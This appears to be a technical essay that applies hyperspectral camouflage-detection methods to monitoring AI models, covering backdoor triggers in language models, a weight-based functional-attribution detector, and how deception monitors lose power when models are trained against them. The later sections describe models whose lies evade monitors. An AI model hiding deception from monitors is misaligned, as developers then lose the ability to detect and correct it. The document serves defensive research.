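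Mikkelsen and Selj measured the reflectance of stacks of oak leaves and of a generic camouflage net. The net reflected less light than the leaves at most wavelengths, and its reflectance rose less steeply above 700 nanometres. Between 800 and 2,200 nanometres, the net's reflectance increased slightly while the leaves' reflectance fell.

At 900 nanometres, one leaf over a black surface reflected 46 per cent of the light and eight leaves reflected 78 per cent, so infrared brightness alone is a weak clue and the shape of the spectrum is a better one. A net can match the background in the directions where foliage varies most but differ from it in directions where foliage hardly varies, like pixel B in the grassland example. Theiler calls this a "cross-plane" anomaly.

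Designers can make camouflage match the spectrum of its background more closely. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A light scattering camouflage membrane with similar solar spectrum reflectance to leaves*, note that chromium oxide, a common military pigment, absorbs visible light much as chlorophyll does but still differs clearly from a real leaf. They used chlorophyll instead, with titanium dioxide particles to scatter light and a salt to hold water. They report that a membrane 0.3 millimetres thick can reach a similarity of 0.976 to a real leaf, where 1 is a perfect match. A detector might still find the membrane, because the remaining difference may lie in a direction where leaves hardly vary.

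Camouflage that matches the background in one place may not match it in another. *Evaluation of military camouflage using hyperspectral satellite data* (Dethye and Vandewal, 2025) compares laboratory spectra of fabrics with every pixel of a satellite image to map where each fabric would blend in.

### Eight hidden targets under a drone

Hupel and Stütz (2022), in *Adopting Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Near Real-Time Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, placed camouflaged objects around a German test site and photographed them from 50 metres up in colour, in five narrower bands from blue to near infrared, and in a thermal band. They then repeated the test with three vegetation indices added, each a ratio such as (infrared − blue)/(infrared + blue). The table gives AUROCs.

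| Target | RX | Local RX | RX with indices | Local RX with indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey tarpaulin on concrete | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Green tarpaulin shaped like a bush | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.995 |
| Artificial grass in high grass | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Grey cars on a road | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| Flat camouflage net | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.991 |
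| Three-dimensional camouflage net | below 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.906 | 0.972 |
| Artificial hedge in shadow | below 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| People in uniform, in shadow | below 0.9 | 0.963 | below 0.9 | 0.966 |

Local RX did better on nearly every target, but Hupel and Stütz chose the best of five window sizes for each one. The best window was 15 pixels across for the people and 121 for the hedge, and an operator who doesn't know what is hidden can't make that choice. The hedge was hard to detect partly because little light reached it, and every band except the thermal one depends on reflected light.

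The indices helped although they contain no new measurements. Linear remixing of the bands leaves RX scores unchanged, but a ratio is nonlinear and can expose a difference in colour that changes in brightness had obscured.

### Targets smaller than a pixel

Many targets fill only part of a pixel, and the sensor then records a mixture. As with the implants described earlier, an opaque target that fills a fraction f of the pixel adds only f times its full deviation and leaves 1 − f times the ground's usual variation. In K bands, the average RX score becomes

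(1 − f)²K + f²s

where s is the score of a pixel that the target fills completely. An ordinary pixel averages K. In 200 bands, a target that fills a fifth of a pixel averages 128 + 0.04s, so it has to lie more than 42 standard deviations from the background mean just to score as high as ordinary ground. A matched filter for the same target would give an output of about 8.5 standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

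Theiler and Ziemann point out a related error in *Local background estimation and the replacement target model*. An analyst who estimates the background in a target pixel from neighbouring pixels may subtract too much, because the target has replaced some of that background.

Tech Briefs' *Hyperspectral Sensing for Defense and Security Applications* cites work from 2001 for the claim that hyperspectral sensors can often detect camouflaged objects that fill as little as 20 per cent of a pixel. The calculation above implies that either those objects differed greatly from vegetation or the analysts knew something about the objects' spectra.

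### When no detector can work

No detector can distinguish targets from background if their measurements have the same distribution. Every detector, from RX to a neural network, divides the possible measurements into those it flags and those it passes. When the distributions match, the flagged region contains the same share of targets as of background, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. This is true even of the likelihood ratio, the best possible detector, because it equals 1 everywhere.

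When the match is imperfect, the total variation distance limits what a detector can achieve. For background probabilities p(v) and target probabilities q(v) over a set of values v, it is

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

This equals the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a sensor sorts pixels into five brightness levels, and an analyst wants to detect two invented nets on grass:

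| Brightness level | Grass | Net A | Net B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Both nets have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the grass, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, no detector that uses only this sensor can find more than 11 per cent of either net's pixels.

Net B comes close to this limit. Flagging level 5 finds 10 per cent of its pixels without any false alarms, and flagging a random 1 per cent of all other pixels raises the total to 10.9 per cent. Net A is much harder to detect because its most suspicious level is only twice as common on the net as on grass. With 1 per cent false alarms, an analyst can find at most 2 per cent of the net, by flagging a random tenth of the pixels at level 4.

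The limit also applies to anything an analyst computes from the same measurements. The vegetation indices helped because RX had not used all the information in the bands, but they could not have helped detect a target that matched the background perfectly in those bands. Activation monitors can also fail against models or inputs adapted to them.

### Adding a measurement

A new measurement can raise the limit if it adds information that the old ones lack. Suppose a second sensor gives readings with the same percentages as in the table, and its readings are independent of the first sensor's on both grass and net. An analyst who flags only pixels at level 4 on both sensors gets false alarms on 1 per cent of the grass and finds 4 per cent of net A, twice as much as before. If the second sensor always gave the same reading as the first, the analyst would gain nothing.

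More bands can provide new information. Manolakis (2002), in *Detection Algorithms for Hyperspectral Imaging Applications*, writes that the finer spectral detail of hyperspectral sensors can make small targets easier to detect than with multispectral sensors, which have only a few broad bands. Measuring a different physical property, such as heat, can also provide new information. Hupel and Stütz had not planned to use the grey cars as targets, but added them because they resembled the road in colour but not in heat.

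Camouflage designers can respond to extra sensors too. Wetzel's *Using Optical Spectroscopy to Develop Camouflage Technology* describes a design that covers optical, thermal infrared, terahertz and microwave bands. But each added band gives the designer another property to match with the same material.

### Comparing two dates

A camouflage net may match a field in general without matching each patch it covers, and an earlier image shows what those patches used to look like. Acito, Diani and Corsini (2017), in *Introductory view of anomalous change detection in hyperspectral images*, consider changes made when someone adds, removes or moves a small object after the first image is taken and before the second.

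Many methods begin by subtracting one image from the other. Theiler warns that this is too sensitive to differences that affect the whole scene, such as lighting. A better method learns how ordinary pixels change. Let x and y be a pixel's values on the two dates. For an ordinary pixel, they come from the joint distribution p(x, y). For an anomalous change, Theiler assumes that each value is ordinary by itself but that the two are unrelated, so their joint probability is p(x)p(y). The likelihood ratio is then

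p(x)p(y) / p(x, y)

If the distributions are Gaussian, taking the logarithm, doubling it and dropping the constant gives the change score:

zᵀC⁻¹z − xᵀX⁻¹x − yᵀY⁻¹y

Here x and y have their means subtracted, and z joins them into one vector. C is the covariance matrix of z, and X and Y are the covariance matrices of x and y, one for each date.

We can reuse the numbers from the grassland example for one band on two dates instead of two bands on one date. The variance on each date is 25 and the covariance between dates is 20. The table gives each pixel's deviations from the mean in percentage points.

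| Pixel | First date | Second date | Score of the pair | Sum of separate scores | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright grass | +5 | +5 | 1.1 | 2 | −0.9 |
| Pale rock | +15 | +15 | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Bright grass, later under a net | +5 | −5 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The net is only one standard deviation from the mean, so it looks ordinary in the second image. Applying RX to the pair of images gives the net and the rock the same score of 10. The change score separates them because the rock is unusual on both dates, while the net is unusual only in combination with what was there before.

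The comparison detects changes more easily when the two images of unchanged ground agree more closely. At the correlation of 0.8 in this example, a patch whose new value is unrelated to its old one has an average change score of 3.6, compared with 0 for ordinary grass. At a correlation of 0.99, the average would be more than 98. Analysts therefore correct the images first. *A theoretical Gaussian framework for anomalous change detection in hyperspectral images* (Acito, Diani and Corsini, 2017) describes ways to compensate for changes in illumination and atmosphere and to reduce the effect of imperfect alignment.

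Change detection misses an object that was already in the first image and has not moved. A longer series of images may help. Theiler and Adler-Golden extend the method to more than two images in *Detection of Ephemeral Changes in Sequences of Images*.

### Evidence from the weights instead of the activations

For a neural network, a second kind of evidence could come from how its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures whether an output depends on the same weights as the model's outputs on trusted examples. The program makes many small random changes to the weights, using clean data to keep the model close to its trained state. After each change, it measures the loss on the test input and on every trusted example. The loss is high when the altered model gives a low probability to the original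 output. The program then correlates the test input's losses with those of each trusted example, averages the correlations, and treats a low average as suspicious.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A change to the weights that damages its wing detection should raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. If the classifier answers "aeroplane" only because a picture contains a backdoor trigger, the loss on that picture should rise and fall in response to different weight changes.

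The paper tested this on 25 combinations of backdoor attack and image dataset, with 5 per cent of the training images poisoned. It rated each defence on a scale where 0.5 means the defence has no effect and 1 means it stops an attack that otherwise always succeeds, without reducing accuracy. The best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1 per cent of the images poisoned, the lead shrank, with averages of 0.63 and 0.59.

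The results on language models were more striking. The table gives AUROCs after the longest training tested for each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Best other activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
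| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B adapted to a Mahalanobis monitor | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution did well even on the software-engineer trigger, where Mahalanobis detectors were close to chance, and it did no worse when the model was adapted to a Mahalanobis monitor. This is good evidence that the two methods rely on different information. The paper did not test functional attribution against a model adapted to functional attribution itself.

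Every triggered answer in these tests was also the same hostile phrase, so a program that read only the text could have caught it. A test on a "quirky" addition model avoids this problem, because the model answers "True" or "False" whether it follows the correct rule or the faulty one. Functional attribution perfectly separated the cases in which the model followed each rule, although it analysed all the test cases together and used questions no harder than those in training. The paper did not test deception.

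The method needs relatively few trusted examples. On one image model, 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, although the program used another 2,500 clean images to guide the changes to the weights. The method also tolerated contamination far better than RX does in high dimensions. When 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the same backdoor, the basic version's AUROC fell only from 0.984 to 0.931.

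The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, each input took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation detectors needed about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million conversations would occupy the chip for about 300 days, and 10,000 flagged ones for three days. The paper therefore suggests using functional attribution as the second stage after an activation monitor with a low threshold. This saves computing time but loses some of the benefit of independent evidence, because the second stage never receives a target that the first has missed. The operator could also send the second stage a random sample of unflagged conversations.

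### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer who updates a model usually keeps the old version and can run the same text through both. The old activation serves as the first image, x, and the new activation as y. The change score then identifies texts whose new activations are unexpected given their old ones. We know of no published test of this score on language models, so what follows is our own reasoning.

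Comparing a model's activations before and after an update could remove many harmless anomalies. A question in Icelandic may be unusual for both versions and would then get a low change score. A prompt with a backdoor trigger planted during the update could get a higher score, because only the new version would respond to the trigger differently from ordinary text.

Duan repaired probes after an update by fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. The chronochrome, a remote-sensing detector, fits a similar map between two images and applies RX to the map's errors. In the grassland table, it predicts a deviation of +4 on the second date for the patch under the net, but the actual deviation is −5, which gives a score of 9. For the rock, it predicts +12 and the actual deviation is +15, which gives a score of 1. A developer could score the errors of Duan's map in the same way.

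Model updates are harder to handle than seasonal changes. Developers update a model to change its behaviour, so many large differences will be intentional. If the old version was already deceptive in the same way, the comparison will miss the deception, just as it would miss a vehicle parked before the first flight. The calculation needs more data, because two activations of 4,096 numbers make a joint vector of 8,192. Someone also has to supply text that triggers the new behaviour, or run both versions on live traffic.

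Comparing the two versions' scores on ordinary tests is a poor substitute. *Functional Attribution* includes an experiment on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, trained first on clean images and then with a backdoor. Most of the difference between the two sets of weights lay in directions that hardly affected performance on clean images.

### When a monitor becomes part of training

A test can give less independent evidence about a target when its designers made it to pass that test. Gao and colleagues chose the amount of titanium dioxide in their membrane to meet a US military specification for wavelengths from 760 to 1,200 nanometres. An inspector who sees the membrane pass a test in that range therefore learns little about how it would look at other wavelengths.

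The same applies to a developer who trains a model to get low scores from a deception monitor. Training can lower the scores by making the model more honest, or by changing its activations so that the monitor no longer detects the model's lies. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

Suppose a model lies on 100 prompts and the monitor flags 90 of the lies. After training, the model answers honestly on 80 of those 90 prompts, but on the other 10 it still lies and the monitor no longer flags it. The monitor still misses the 10 lies it missed before training, so 20 undetected lies remain. Training has removed most of the lies, but the monitor's detection rate has dropped from 90 per cent to zero, and a developer who trusted the monitor would conclude that the model had stopped lying.

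A second monitor that played no part in training could reveal the problem. If it catches 90 per cent of lies and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it would flag 18 of the 20 remaining lies. A second probe trained on the same layer and examples would probably catch fewer, because changes that defeat one probe may well defeat the other. A monitor that uses a different kind of evidence, such as functional attribution, is a safer choice.

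Choosing whichever of 20 versions scores lowest on the second monitor favours versions whose lies that monitor misses, even if no training step used the score. Retraining whenever the monitor raises an alarm has a similar effect over time. A developer who wants a trustworthy final check should therefore reserve at least one monitor for it and run that monitor rarely.
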